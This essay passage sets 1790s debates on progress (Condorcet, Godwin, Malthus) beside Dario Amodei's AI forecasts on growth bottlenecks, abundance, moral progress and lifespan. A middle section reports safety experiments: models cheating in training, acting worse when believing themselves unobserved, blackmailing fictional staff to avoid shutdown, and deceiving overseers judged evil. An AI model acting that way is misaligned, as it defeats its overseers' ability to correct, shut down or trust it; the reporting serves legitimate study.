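By this formula, Amodei's forecast that AI will compress a century of biology into ten years is demanding. Even if AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, the overall speedup reaches tenfold only if no more than 9% of the original time is work that can't be sped up. In a century of research, that allows about nine years of waiting for cells, animals, patients and officials, counting only steps that must happen one after another.

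Amodei, who has thought about this problem more than most forecasters, treats intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asks how much adding more of it helps when everything else stays the same. He names five things that limit the benefit. The outside world moves at its own speed, since cells take time to divide and people take time to reply. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even clever theorists have to wait for a new accelerator. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and reluctance to change. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible.

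Economists describe the same problem as one of "weak links", essential tasks that other work can't easily replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is one half, and the supply of the slow inputs stays fixed, the standard equation for output reduces to the formula above, with s as the slow part's share of costs. If it is one, output grows by a factor of k^(1 − s). A tenfold improvement in 70% of the work then yields a fivefold gain, a hundredfold improvement yields a 25-fold gain, and there is no ceiling. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy therefore depend heavily on this number, which nobody has measured for a world in which machines do most of the thinking.

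Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, recently estimated a weak-link model from the history of automation in the United States. In their model, machines improve quickly at the tasks they have taken over, while the remaining tasks improve at the slow pace of human workers and hold back total output. Automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The estimate assumes that AI will take over tasks much as earlier machines did, and it would not hold if an AI system learned most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

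Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, considered that case in 2025. He separated "bottleneck" work, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work it could do without. If AI can do all the bottleneck work, companies will eventually have it do so, and output then grows in line with computing power. Human labour no longer limits growth in his model because nothing essential depends on it. The two results are compatible. The difference between them is how soon AI can do every essential task, including the physical ones, and building robots and power stations takes time even if designing them doesn't.

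### Getting round the slow part

Amodei argues that the limits he lists loosen with time, and that only the laws of physics are absolute. A clever researcher who can't speed up an animal experiment may find a way to get the same answer from cells in a dish. Amodei makes the same argument about poor countries, where the slow step is often reaching people rather than inventing things. Malaria has to be treated each time someone catches it, so a vaccine that works after one dose would remove most of the logistics.

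In the formula, this means that intelligence lowers s as well as raising k, and lowering s increases the total speed-up far more. With s at 0.3 and k at 100, the total speed-up is 3.3. Making the fast part ten times faster barely changes that, while halving the slow share to 0.15 nearly doubles it, to 6.3. Ammonia lowered the slow share in farming. A nineteenth-century farmer who wanted more nitrogen had to wait for cattle to eat and clover to grow, while his successor could buy it by the sack.

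Some readers think Amodei is still too cautious. In a forum discussion of his essay, one commenter argued that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks can't be bypassed, because AI will apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has spent on any topic. This is reasonable for each bottleneck taken separately, but the slowest necessary step sets the pace, so very fast progress would require a way round every one of them.

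Another commenter expected energy production to grow more than ten-billionfold by 2035 if AI beats the best human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control goes as fast as possible. Physics doesn't rule this out, but people now use about 20 terawatts, and ten billion times that is over a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the equipment would have to be in space. Production would have to double every three months for eight years, even at the start, when there would be few machines to do the mining and launches. An Anthropic employee who replied in the same discussion thought civilisation would probably build on that scale eventually, but put the odds of it happening within five to ten years of powerful AI at 30–40%.

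Amodei's figures for poor countries are less extreme but still very ambitious. He describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world grows by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for long periods. He says that 20% would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. China's level is about $13,000, and reaching it at 20% a year takes ten years if the population doesn't grow. The region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, which makes it twelve. Malthus also argued that population growth offsets gains in output, but here it only delays them.

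### Would AI end scarcity?

Demis Hassabis has said he expects AI to bring "radical abundance". Food in rich countries gives some idea of what abundance does to the rest of an economy. Malthus mocked Godwin's estimate that half an hour of work a day from each man would supply society's needs. Farm work in the United States now averages two or three minutes a day per person across the whole population, not counting the work of making tractors and fertilizer. American households spent over 40% of their budgets on food in 1901 and spend about 13% now. As food became cheaper, they kept working and moved their spending to housing, medical care and education, where costs had fallen much less.

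Cheap intelligence would probably do something similar, so it matters which things would remain scarce. Nobody can make much more land, but people can use less of it. Godwin quoted an estimate that an Englishman's diet took two and three-quarter acres, two of them for meat. The world now has about an acre and a half of farmland per person. Growing food indoors could greatly reduce the land needed. In 2020 Senthold Asseng and colleagues calculated that wheat grown under lamps in ten layers could yield at least 220 times as much per hectare as the average field.

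Growing food under lamps would take a lot of energy. A person eats about 3 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, and lamps and plants together turn perhaps 2% of the electricity they use into food energy. Feeding everyone this way would take about 50 terawatts, two and a half times what people now use. Fertilizer already depends on energy in a similar way on a smaller scale, since making ammonia takes a lot of natural gas. Workarounds often replace one limiting factor with another, frequently energy.

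Energy is a much looser limit than land was in 1798. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much power as people use, and AI could help to design cheaper panels, batteries and reactors. But if energy use rose by 20% a year, in step with Amodei's dream scenario, it would equal all that sunlight in about fifty years. At 3% a year, this would take about three centuries. For economic growth to continue, it would have to use much less energy, or the equipment would have to move off the planet.

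Materials follow a similar pattern. Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but in the 1850s it was a precious metal. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found how to extract it with electricity, and it became cheap enough for saucepans. A better process can make a common element plentiful, and recycling can keep a rare one in use. Neither shortens the time it takes to open a new mine, which is usually well over a decade from discovery to production. AI could speed up the design and perhaps the search for ore, but the mine would still need local consent and construction.

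Some goods would stay scarce even with unlimited energy and perfect recycling, because people want them partly for their rarity. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods. They include a house on the best beach, a place at the most selective university and an original Vermeer, of which fewer than forty survive. AI can produce a flawless copy of the painting, which may satisfy most people who want a beautiful picture, but the copy doesn't add to the number of originals. If everyone becomes ten times richer, everyone can bid ten times as much for the beach house, so the same person gets it.

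## Whether knowledge makes people and societies better

The world grows enough food for everybody, yet about one person in twelve goes hungry. Knowing how to make something plentiful doesn't guarantee that people will be better off, so the argument from accelerating progress needs its last premise, that knowledge leads to well-being. Condorcet and Godwin held a strong form of this premise. They thought knowledge would make people kinder and governments more just, as well as making everyone richer.

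### Truth, happiness and virtue

Condorcet believed that an unbreakable chain linked truth, happiness and virtue, and he gave several arguments for it. He argued that people often harm others because they have misjudged their own interests, and would behave better if they understood them. Good laws could also bring private interest into line with the common interest. He doubted that anyone could name a crime that did not come from bad laws, institutions or prejudices. He also thought that prosperity itself disposes people to kindness and justice. He relied largely on knowledge of morals and politics, which he expected to improve people's motives much as physics improves their tools.

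In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, Godwin defined a voluntary action as one a person does for the sake of consequences he foresees. Anyone who acts voluntarily has therefore judged those consequences to be good. Even a drunkard, Godwin thought, is convinced at his first lapse that he has an excellent reason to drink. Such judgements are opinions, and evidence can correct them. Godwin held that vice rests on ignorance and error, so truth, once "adequately communicated", will remove it.

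The obvious objection to the idea that knowledge makes people better is that passion overpowers reason. Godwin answered that if you tell a man at the height of lust that his father is dead, or that someone has stolen his favourite horse, his desire vanishes at once. If a mere statement can overcome passion, he reasoned, better statements should be able to do so regularly. But the news works only because the man loves his father and values the horse. The theft of a stranger's horse would hardly distract him. Facts change what people do through what they already care about, but Godwin needed facts that would make people care about strangers.

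The words "adequately communicated" also mean that no failure to persuade could count against Godwin's theory, because he blames the teacher for not being patient or clear enough. He did make one claim that events can test, which is that a properly informed convert to the truth would hardly ever abandon it, so the number of converts would keep growing unless a comet or a new Attila intervened.

### Condorcet's political forecasts

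Condorcet's forecasts are much easier to check, although he gave almost no dates.

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole New World would soon be independent | Haiti became independent in 1804, and most of Spanish America and Brazil by 1825. Canada followed in stages from 1867, and a few territories remain dependent | Fulfilled |
| Europeans would respect the independence of Africa and Asia | European states had taken all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia by 1914. Most colonies there and in Asia became independent between 1945 and 1975 | Failed for 150 years, then partly fulfilled |
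| Slavery would survive only in history books and on the stage | France abolished it in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Britain abolished it in most of its colonies by an act of 1833, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888 | Fulfilled in law, though forced labour continues |
| Women would have equal rights | French law required wives to obey their husbands from 1804 to 1938. Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893 and in France in 1944. The Taliban closed secondary schools to Afghan girls in 2021 | Partly fulfilled |
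| Common funds would support the old, widows and orphans | Germany introduced old-age insurance in 1889, Britain insured widows and orphans in 1925, and the United States began Social Security in 1935. About half the world's people now have some form of social protection | Fulfilled in rich countries, partly elsewhere |
| Nations would come to treat war as a crime and give it up | Napoleon's wars lasted until 1815, and two world wars followed. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving a state | Failed |

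This is a good record for a man writing in 1793, when few people anywhere could vote and most of the Americas belonged to European kings. It is weaker evidence for his theory, because the changes he foresaw often happened in ways he did not expect.

Condorcet thought that growing sugar in Africa would end the slave trade. In fact, enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt, British campaigners spent decades lobbying Parliament, and the United States fought a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Moral argument mattered, especially in Britain, but technical knowledge sometimes worked against it. Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793, while Condorcet was writing. The gin cleaned cotton quickly, which made the crop profitable across the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from 0.7 million in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

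Condorcet's forecast for Africa went wrong in a similar way. He had expected Europeans to become too enlightened about their own rights to violate other people's. By the end of the nineteenth century many Europeans did enjoy more rights at home, but their governments still conquered the continent with the help of steamboats, quinine and machine guns.

Condorcet predicted that European settlers would civilise the "savage nations" of the Americas or cause them to disappear, "even without conquest". The native population of the United States fell from perhaps 600,000 in 1800 to 237,000 in 1900, through disease, war and forced removal. Condorcet strongly condemned European treachery and bloodshed in Africa and Asia, but he mentioned the disappearance of whole peoples without treating it as a harm caused by progress.

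Social insurance is the best evidence for his view that good laws can align interests. The science of probability made it possible, as he had said, and it works even when nobody involved is especially kind. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced it largely to draw workers away from the socialists.

### Writing during the Terror

Condorcet wrote all this while hiding in Paris from the government of the revolution he admired. The Convention, the French parliament, ordered his arrest in July 1793 after he attacked its new constitution, and he stayed hidden for nearly nine months. The revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror. At the end of the *Sketch* he describes a philosopher who takes refuge in thoughts of humanity's future, where even the memory of his persecutors cannot follow him. The passage is moving, but he never explains why a nation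 he considered among the most enlightened was killing its philosophers.

He could have replied that a few bad years don't refute a trend over centuries, and France did abolish the death penalty in 1981. The Terror is harder for Godwin to explain. In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre argued very well before the French assembly that the death penalty was unjust and did not prevent crime. By 1794 he was the most prominent member of the committee that directed the executions. It is hard to argue that he had not been an adequately informed convert to the case against them.

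### Malthus's experiment with the equal society

Godwin blamed institutions for most vice. He thought oppression, servility and fraud grew out of the system of property and would die out if everybody lived in plenty and shared equally. Malthus replied that institutions are "mere feathers that float on the surface" compared with deeper causes of misery.

Malthus's thought experiment grants Godwin everything he asked for. Britain has no war, unhealthy trades or crowded cities. People share the farm work and the harvest, form couples freely without marriage, and feel benevolent towards everyone. But population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically, so food runs short and hungry people begin to steal. People call a convention, which divides up the land and protects each share, with the death penalty if necessary. To limit births, it makes every man support his own children. Unmarried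 mothers bear most of the disgrace, because everyone can see who the mother is. Later generations are born into a country where all the land is already owned, so they must work for the owners. Within a few decades Britain is again divided into proprietors and labourers, and self-love is again the main motive in society.

Malthus designs his thought experiment well, removing bad institutions and bad motives, leaving scarcity in place, and asking whether vice returns. But he decides the answer by assuming that his benevolent Britons have as many children as nature allows and never consider what will happen to those children, which seems at odds with their benevolence. Godwin corrects this assumption by replying that sensible people would have fewer children.

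Real hunger has mixed effects. In Ireland, the number of people sent for trial almost doubled between 1845 and 1847, as the potato famine took hold. In the summer of 1847, public soup kitchens there were also feeding some three million people a day. Plenty doesn't seem to be the main reason people become less violent, either. Historians estimate that England's yearly homicide rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century to fewer than 2 by about 1800, before industry had made ordinary people much richer. The rate is about 1 today.

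### What Godwin took back

Godwin undermined his own premise more than Malthus did. In the first edition of *Political Justice*, he asked whether you should save Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid from a burning palace if you could save only one. Godwin chose Fénelon, who was about to write a book that would improve thousands of readers. He held that the choice should be the same even if the chambermaid were your own mother, because her being yours did not change who was worth more to others.

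Godwin never gave up that verdict, but he did change his mind about what moves people to act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a note from 1800 in which he listed three errors in the book. He had paid too little attention to pleasure and pain as the basis of morality, forgotten that "feeling, and not judgment, is the source of human actions", and condemned private affections without qualification. He credited the philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* with correcting the last two. Scholars also see the influence of Mary Wollstonecraft, the author of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, whom he married in 1797. He came to think that people learn from family and friends how to do others good, and can then extend this concern to strangers.

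This means that knowing the truth doesn't by itself make people act well. Knowledge still helps, since a kind person who understands medicine can do more good than one who doesn't, but the result depends on the person's kindness too. Knowledge also builds up in a way that kindness does not, because a student can start from Newton's results while every child has to learn from the beginning to care about other people. Godwin's comparison of spreading truth to a falling body that gathers speed therefore doesn't apply to virtue. Condorcet's argument about good laws is stronger, because laws and institutions last from one generation to the next.

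### Two kinds of progress

Galluzzo, in *The Singularity in the 1790s*, argues that Godwin confused political emancipation with technical mastery. Enlightenment writers used Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity, as an emblem of both. In 1793 Godwin described a future without war, crime or government, in which people have conquered sleep and sexual desire and are "perhaps" immortal. Galluzzo reads this as an early version of the technological singularity. He thinks Godwin later separated emancipation from mastery, keeping his politics but accepting the limits of the body and of nature. Mary Shelley, Godwin's daughter, made the confusion her theme in *Frankenstein* (1818), whose hero tries to defeat death and ends up destroying his family.

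The distinction is sound, and the cotton gin is a good example of mastery growing at the expense of freedom. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 while it imprisoned people for criticising the government. An AI forecast that moves from cured diseases to a free and peaceful world needs a separate argument for the freedom and peace.

Galluzzo is less convincing about Godwin. Godwin had set his thoughts on immortality apart as conjecture, so he had some idea of the difference from the start. The older Godwin was also hardly resigned to natural limits. In 1820 he still believed the earth could feed many times its population at the time.

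Galluzzo also recommends a socialism that deliberately slows growth. This does not follow from the distinction, because if the two kinds of progress are separate, slowing one need not advance the other. They also sometimes help each other. The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, made it easier for women to finish long professional training, and so advanced the equality of the sexes that Condorcet advocated.

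### Would people share the abundance?

In AI forecasts, the premise often becomes a hope that everyone will benefit once machines make goods and services cheap. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health. A new drug helps patients whoever discovers it, but both sides in a conflict can use AI. He therefore wanted democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it to bring other countries into their coalition. This plan relies on power and doesn't require knowledge to make rulers more virtuous.

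Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel written to provoke a public debate. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, and lists what a national security adviser should worry about. Two of his worries apply even if the geniuses do exactly what their owners tell them. A dictator or a rogue company could use them to dominate the world, and even their peaceful participation in the economy could concentrate wealth to an extreme degree.

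The Industrial Revolution shows that the gains can take a long time to spread. The economist Robert Allen calculated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output between 1840 and 1900, when employers needed workers and workers could strike and, increasingly, vote.

AI could remove that pressure. Amodei worries that democracy may stop working if the economy no longer needs most of the population. Workers in 1840 could bargain because the economy needed their labour, so the industrial precedent is less reassuring than it looks.

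A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticises Amodei for expecting the rich to solve the problem out of a strong sense of obligation to society, and dismisses the idea with "fat chance". The scepticism about generosity is reasonable, but the post leaves out that Amodei also says a problem this large will need government action, and suggests progressive taxation. That is closer to Condorcet's insurance funds, which pay out whether or not the rich feel generous. It works only if governments can still tax the owners of AI, so the tax is more secure if voters pass it while companies still need them.

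### Would a more intelligent system be a better one?

Some people hope that a highly intelligent machine would be good because it was intelligent. Godwin made this argument about humans in an appendix to *Political Justice*. He reasoned that virtue is the desire for everyone's happiness and that nobody can strongly desire what he barely understands, so an honest ploughman cannot be as virtuous as Cato, the Roman statesman. He also thought that great talent was unlikely to exist without virtue, because vice always comes from "narrow views" and a man who thinks about whole nations is less likely to see himself as the only thing that matters. He wrote that even Milton's devil rebelled out of a sense of justice, and that Caesar and Alexander probably believed their conquests served the general good.

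Caesar is a strange example for Godwin to use. Ancient writers put the number killed in his conquest of Gaul at a million, and Caesar's good opinion of his own motives did not prevent those deaths. Godwin himself conceded that some very talented people give little thought to morality, and that clever people are good at inventing excuses.

The opposite view is that ability and goals are independent. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program that gets stronger, for example, doesn't start to care whether its opponent enjoys the game. The thesis develops an idea from Hume, the writer who changed Godwin's mind. Hume argued that reason works out how to get what we want but doesn't determine what we want.

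One reply is that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them. But discovering them would make the mind better only if it were also motivated to act on them. A swindler can understand why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to look honest.

A better reply is that the thesis concerns what is possible and is little guide to what companies are likely to build. Amodei argues that language models learn a wide range of human characters from their training text, and that later training selects among them. If so, a decent model is far more likely than it would be if developers picked a mind at random. He therefore rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. But human writing also contains murderers and rebellious robots, and he thinks a model could pick up those roles too.

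Amodei also points out that people who are able to kill on a huge scale may be less likely to want to. Someone who can make a biological weapon has probably spent years earning a doctorate and has a career to lose. There are terrible exceptions. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Still, Godwin may have noticed a real pattern like this and credited it to knowledge, when it came from the patience and stability that a long education demands. An AI that gives the same skill to anyone who asks would break the pattern.

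Experiments on AI models suggest that conduct can change a great deal while ability stays the same. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks where it could cheat, and told it not to. The model cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was bad. When the researchers instead told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training, the wider bad behaviour went away, although the model had not become any more or less intelligent.

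Tests of conduct also become less informative as models improve. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. When a more able model scores higher, it may therefore behave better in general, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

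Tests so far give little support to the hope that AI models become good as they become more able. Amodei lists deception, scheming, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that developers have seen. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Anthropic also tested leading models from the other major developers, and they often did the same. These results show that very able models can behave badly, though they don't show that ability makes models worse.

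In another experiment, Claude misbehaved for something like a moral reason. After Anthropic gave it training data suggesting that the company was evil, Claude deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions, because it believed it should work against evil people. Godwin would have recognised the problem, since he wanted people both to follow their own judgement and to be completely candid about it.

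Critics object that such experiments are artificial, because the researchers set up situations that practically invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only in hindsight. The cheating experiment supports his reply, because Anthropic ran it in real training environments.

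## Disease and the length of life

Medicine turns knowledge into well-being more reliably than any other field, because a vaccine protects whoever receives it, whatever their motives, while moral knowledge can leave people's conduct unchanged. It is also the one field in which Condorcet, Godwin and the AI forecasters all made predictions about the same thing, the length of life, and in which Malthus made a counter-prediction. We can now check the older predictions against two centuries of death records.

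The predictions concern life expectancy and maximum lifespan, which people easily confuse. Life expectancy is the average age at death under current death rates, so infant deaths lower it sharply. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches. Preventing child deaths can double a country's life expectancy without changing its maximum lifespan.

### What they predicted in the 1790s

Condorcet expected medicine to "put a period to" contagious diseases and to those caused by climate, food and certain trades. He thought it could probably do the same for almost every other disease, once doctors had found its remote causes. He relied on ordinary improvements such as wholesome food, better houses, moderate exercise, and an end to both extreme poverty and extreme wealth. He supposed that people would one day die only of extraordinary accidents or slow decay, and that no one could assign a limit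 to the time before that decay. He added that man would certainly not become immortal.

He first suggested that the natural term of life, the age at which a person would die even without illness or accident, would lengthen. A few lines later he concluded that the average length of life would increase for ever. But the average can rise by decades while the natural term stays the same, so evidence that the average is rising is not evidence that the natural term is.

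Malthus granted that the average length of life varies with climate, food and manners, but he denied that this variation amounted to a steady increase. He also doubted whether the natural duration of life had made "the smallest perceptible advance" since authentic history began. He considered the objection that the world might still be too young for any change to show, and replied that if laws of nature could change without any sign, nobody could infer anything from experience. He did allow that careful breeding might lengthen life a little, since longevity is perhaps partly hereditary.

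### Mind over body

Godwin expected longer life to come from the direct action of an improved mind on the body. In a note to *Political Justice*, he contrasted this with the hopes of Francis Bacon and Condorcet, who relied on the growing perfection of art, by which he meant techniques such as medicine. He argued that good news can dispel an illness and grief can cause one, and that a man who walks twenty miles half-heartedly arrives exhausted, but with an absorbing motive he arrives as fresh as he set out. He attributed old age partly to the way adults give up youthful habits for the sake of dignity, take on cares and grow stiff. He believed that cheerfulness keeps the body supple and that benevolence is the surest source of cheerfulness, so better people would live longer. He thought they might live beyond any limit we can assign, but he labelled all this conjecture and called talk of absolute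 immortality idle.

Malthus asked what would happen if the eager walker set out on another twenty miles with double the motive, and then on a third stretch with four times the motive. He answered that the distance would eventually depend on muscle. Malthus had a bad toothache as he wrote, and he noticed that he briefly forgot it when a sentence absorbed him, though he had no doubt that the trouble in the tooth continued. He concluded that the mind can take its attention off a disorder without curing it. He also argued that if mental energy lengthened life, philosophers would outlive retired citizens who pottered about their gardens all morning, and nobody had observed that they did.

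Trials of placebos, inert pills that patients believe are medicine, have mostly supported Malthus. Placebos relieve pain and nausea but don't shrink tumours. Schooling gives Godwin better support, since better-educated people now live longer. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) note in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* that life expectancy also usually rises faster in groups with higher social status, including better-educated ones. But money, safer jobs and less smoking explain much of this advantage, and the maximum age at death is about the same for the best-educated people as for everyone else.

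Malthus also objected that longer lives would make the pressure of population worse. In the long run, a population equals its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy. At today's roughly 130 million births a year, an average life of 73 years gives about 9.5 billion people, and an average of 150 years gives almost 20 billion. Godwin had anticipated this objection, and supposed that people who lived so long would stop having children and become "a people of men, and not of children".

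### The average rose and the maximum hardly moved

World life expectancy was below 30 years until the second half of the nineteenth century, about 45.7 in 1950 and 73 in 2020, according to *Colombian centenarians*, a study of very old people in Colombia. Oeppen and Vaupel's *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002) showed that the record for women, meaning their life expectancy in whichever country had the highest that year, had risen steadily by about three months a year for 160 years. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45.

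Oeppen and Vaupel also collected experts' predictions of a ceiling on life expectancy, which had repeatedly proved wrong. The American statistician Louis Dublin calculated in 1928 that life expectancy could not pass 64.75 years, unaware that women of European descent in New Zealand had already passed it. Condorcet was right about average life expectancy. Malthus had thought it would only vary "to a certain degree", but it has risen from under 30 to 73, far more than he allowed for.

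Malthus has so far been mostly right about the natural term of life. The first person known to have reached 110 was Geert Boomgaard, a Dutchman who died in 1899 and had been a small child when Condorcet wrote. The record is now 122, set by Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997, and nobody has come within two years of it since.

Even that rise of twelve years may be due in large part to more people reaching great ages. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, cite evidence that roughly half of survivors die each year after about age 110. If so, doubling the number of people who reach that age raises the expected record by only about one year, and a thousandfold increase raises it by about ten. Far more people reach great ages today than in 1800, so the record would have risen even if people aged no more slowly.

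McCarthy and Wang therefore looked for a change in ageing itself. They used death rates between the ages of 50 and 100 in 19 rich countries, some going back to the eighteenth century, and grouped people by year of birth. For each group they estimated the age at which the yearly risk of death levels off at about one half. In some countries that age did not change for centuries, and deaths bunched closer to it as more people survived middle age. But among people born between about 1910 and 1940 that age seems to be rising quickly, and since the youngest of them are still in their eighties, the longevity record may rise when they reach extreme ages. How far it rises depends on the model. If the projection comes true, it will be the first large exception to Malthus's observation.

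### Where the extra years came from

Most of the early gain came from fewer children dying. In 1800 roughly 43% of children died before their fifth birthday, and about 4% do now. If those who died young lived one year on average, a life expectancy of 29 means the survivors lived to about 50, and today's 73 means they live to about 76. If the survivors still lived only to 50, cutting child deaths from 43% to 4% would have raised the average from 29 to 48. If child deaths were still at 43%, longer adult lives would have raised it only to 44. Fewer child deaths therefore account for 19 to 29 of the 44 extra years, depending on which change one counts first.

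A country can make this gain only once. Saving the last 4% would add about three years more.

Condorcet was largely right about the causes. In England, the death rate from tuberculosis, the great killer of young adults in his century, had fallen by about four-fifths before the first effective drug arrived in 1947. Historians still argue about how much better food, housing, wages and the isolation of patients each contributed. Clean water and sewers cut deaths from cholera and typhoid. Vaccines had their main effect later, and by one estimate they have saved 154 million lives since 1974, most of them infants'. From about 1970, the gains in rich countries came mostly from adults, who smoked less, took drugs for high blood pressure and survived more heart attacks.

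The average gain of three months a year hides phases of faster and slower progress. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel from the French demographic institute INED, divides the record into periods and finds slower progress during the fight against heart disease than during the fight against infections. Life expectancy can rise steadily on average even if the sources of those gains run out.

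### One disease gone

Condorcet's forecast about contagious disease has proved less accurate than his forecast about the average length of life. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, more than 180 years after Jenner's first vaccination.

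Smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it was an unusually easy target. No animals carried it that could reinfect people, its rash showed on the face and so helped health workers find cases, and a single dose of a cheap, heat-stable vaccine gave years of protection. Health workers could therefore end an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each case. Tuberculosis, by contrast, can lie dormant in the body for decades and still kills more than a million people a year. New diseases have also appeared. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and it has killed more than 40 million people.

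Condorcet could not have known that microbes evolve too. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers had discovered twenty classes of antibiotic by 1962 but only a handful since, the last arguably in 1987, while resistant bacteria kept spreading. He was right, though, that contagious disease would decline in well-run countries, where it was once the main cause of death and now accounts for a small share of deaths in an ordinary year.

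### Are the gains slowing?

Women's record life expectancy has fallen behind its earlier trend. A rise of three months a year from 1840 would have brought it to about 90 years by now, but in 2024 it was 87.1 years in Japan, where women live longer than in any other sizeable country.

S. Jay Olshansky, who has argued for decades that the easy gains in life expectancy are nearly over, studied the longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019 and concluded in 2024 that radical life extension this century was implausible. He estimated that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to live to 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself, according to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a summary in the German sports-medicine journal sportärztezeitung. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, highlights the finding that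 average lifespan rose over those three decades while the maximum did not.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people born in the same year to measure how long actual people live. In the best-performing countries, people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 lived on average about 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, Andrade and colleagues expect gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and they expect none of these groups to live to 100 on average.

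Forecasts of this kind have underestimated lifespans before, so the methods were also tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods gave estimates that were too low. Depending on the method, that bias could explain between 13% and 79% of the predicted slowdown in the best-performing countries, so some slowdown remains in every case. The breakdown by age is stronger evidence because it depends less on forecasting. In Switzerland, over half of the slowdown comes from children under five. Falling death rates at those ages added 0.24 years of life expectancy per birth year before 1939 and 0.07 afterwards, and everyone in those birth years has already passed age five. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 before.

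Bonnet and colleagues found more hopeful evidence by comparing 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the gains had dropped to 55 and 35 days. The longest-lived tenth of regions slowed much less, and in the record-holding regions, most of them in Spain, men gained 96 days a year in the 2010s, more than in the 1990s. If life expectancy were nearing a ceiling, the leading regions would slow first. Instead, the other regions slowed most, largely because of deaths between ages 55 and 74. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* links the wider slowdown after 2011 to weaker progress on heart disease and cancer and to rising body weight.

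These results are consistent with one another. Preventing child deaths can add little more to life expectancy, average lifespans in the places where people live longest show no sign of a limit yet, and the oldest age anyone reaches has barely changed.

### What the AI forecasters predict

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* covers both disease and the length of life. He expects nearly all natural infectious disease to become reliably preventable and treatable in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. This claim is weaker than Condorcet's because Amodei excludes fast-evolving bacteria and leaves open whether the diseases will disappear everywhere, which he thinks depends on poverty. He also expects prevention of Alzheimer's disease and cures for most genetic disease, and he thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more.

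He supports the cancer figure by noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century of that decline would cut the rate by about 87%. That is close enough to his figure to make the forecast reasonable, if AI really does compress a century of progress and if the decline doesn't depend too much on people giving up smoking, since that gain can't be repeated.

His last item is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he repeated the claim at Davos in January 2025, saying that AI might bring the doubling within five to ten years.

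This is the weakest forecast on the list. The highest national life expectancy has risen in a straight line, by about three months a year. Another century at that rate would take Japanese women from 87 to about 112, and reaching 150 would take about 250 years. Amodei argues in a note that a smooth trend is always the sum of many different kinds of progress, so science would probably find some way to continue it. That is a fair reason to expect the straight line to continue, but not to expect a doubling.

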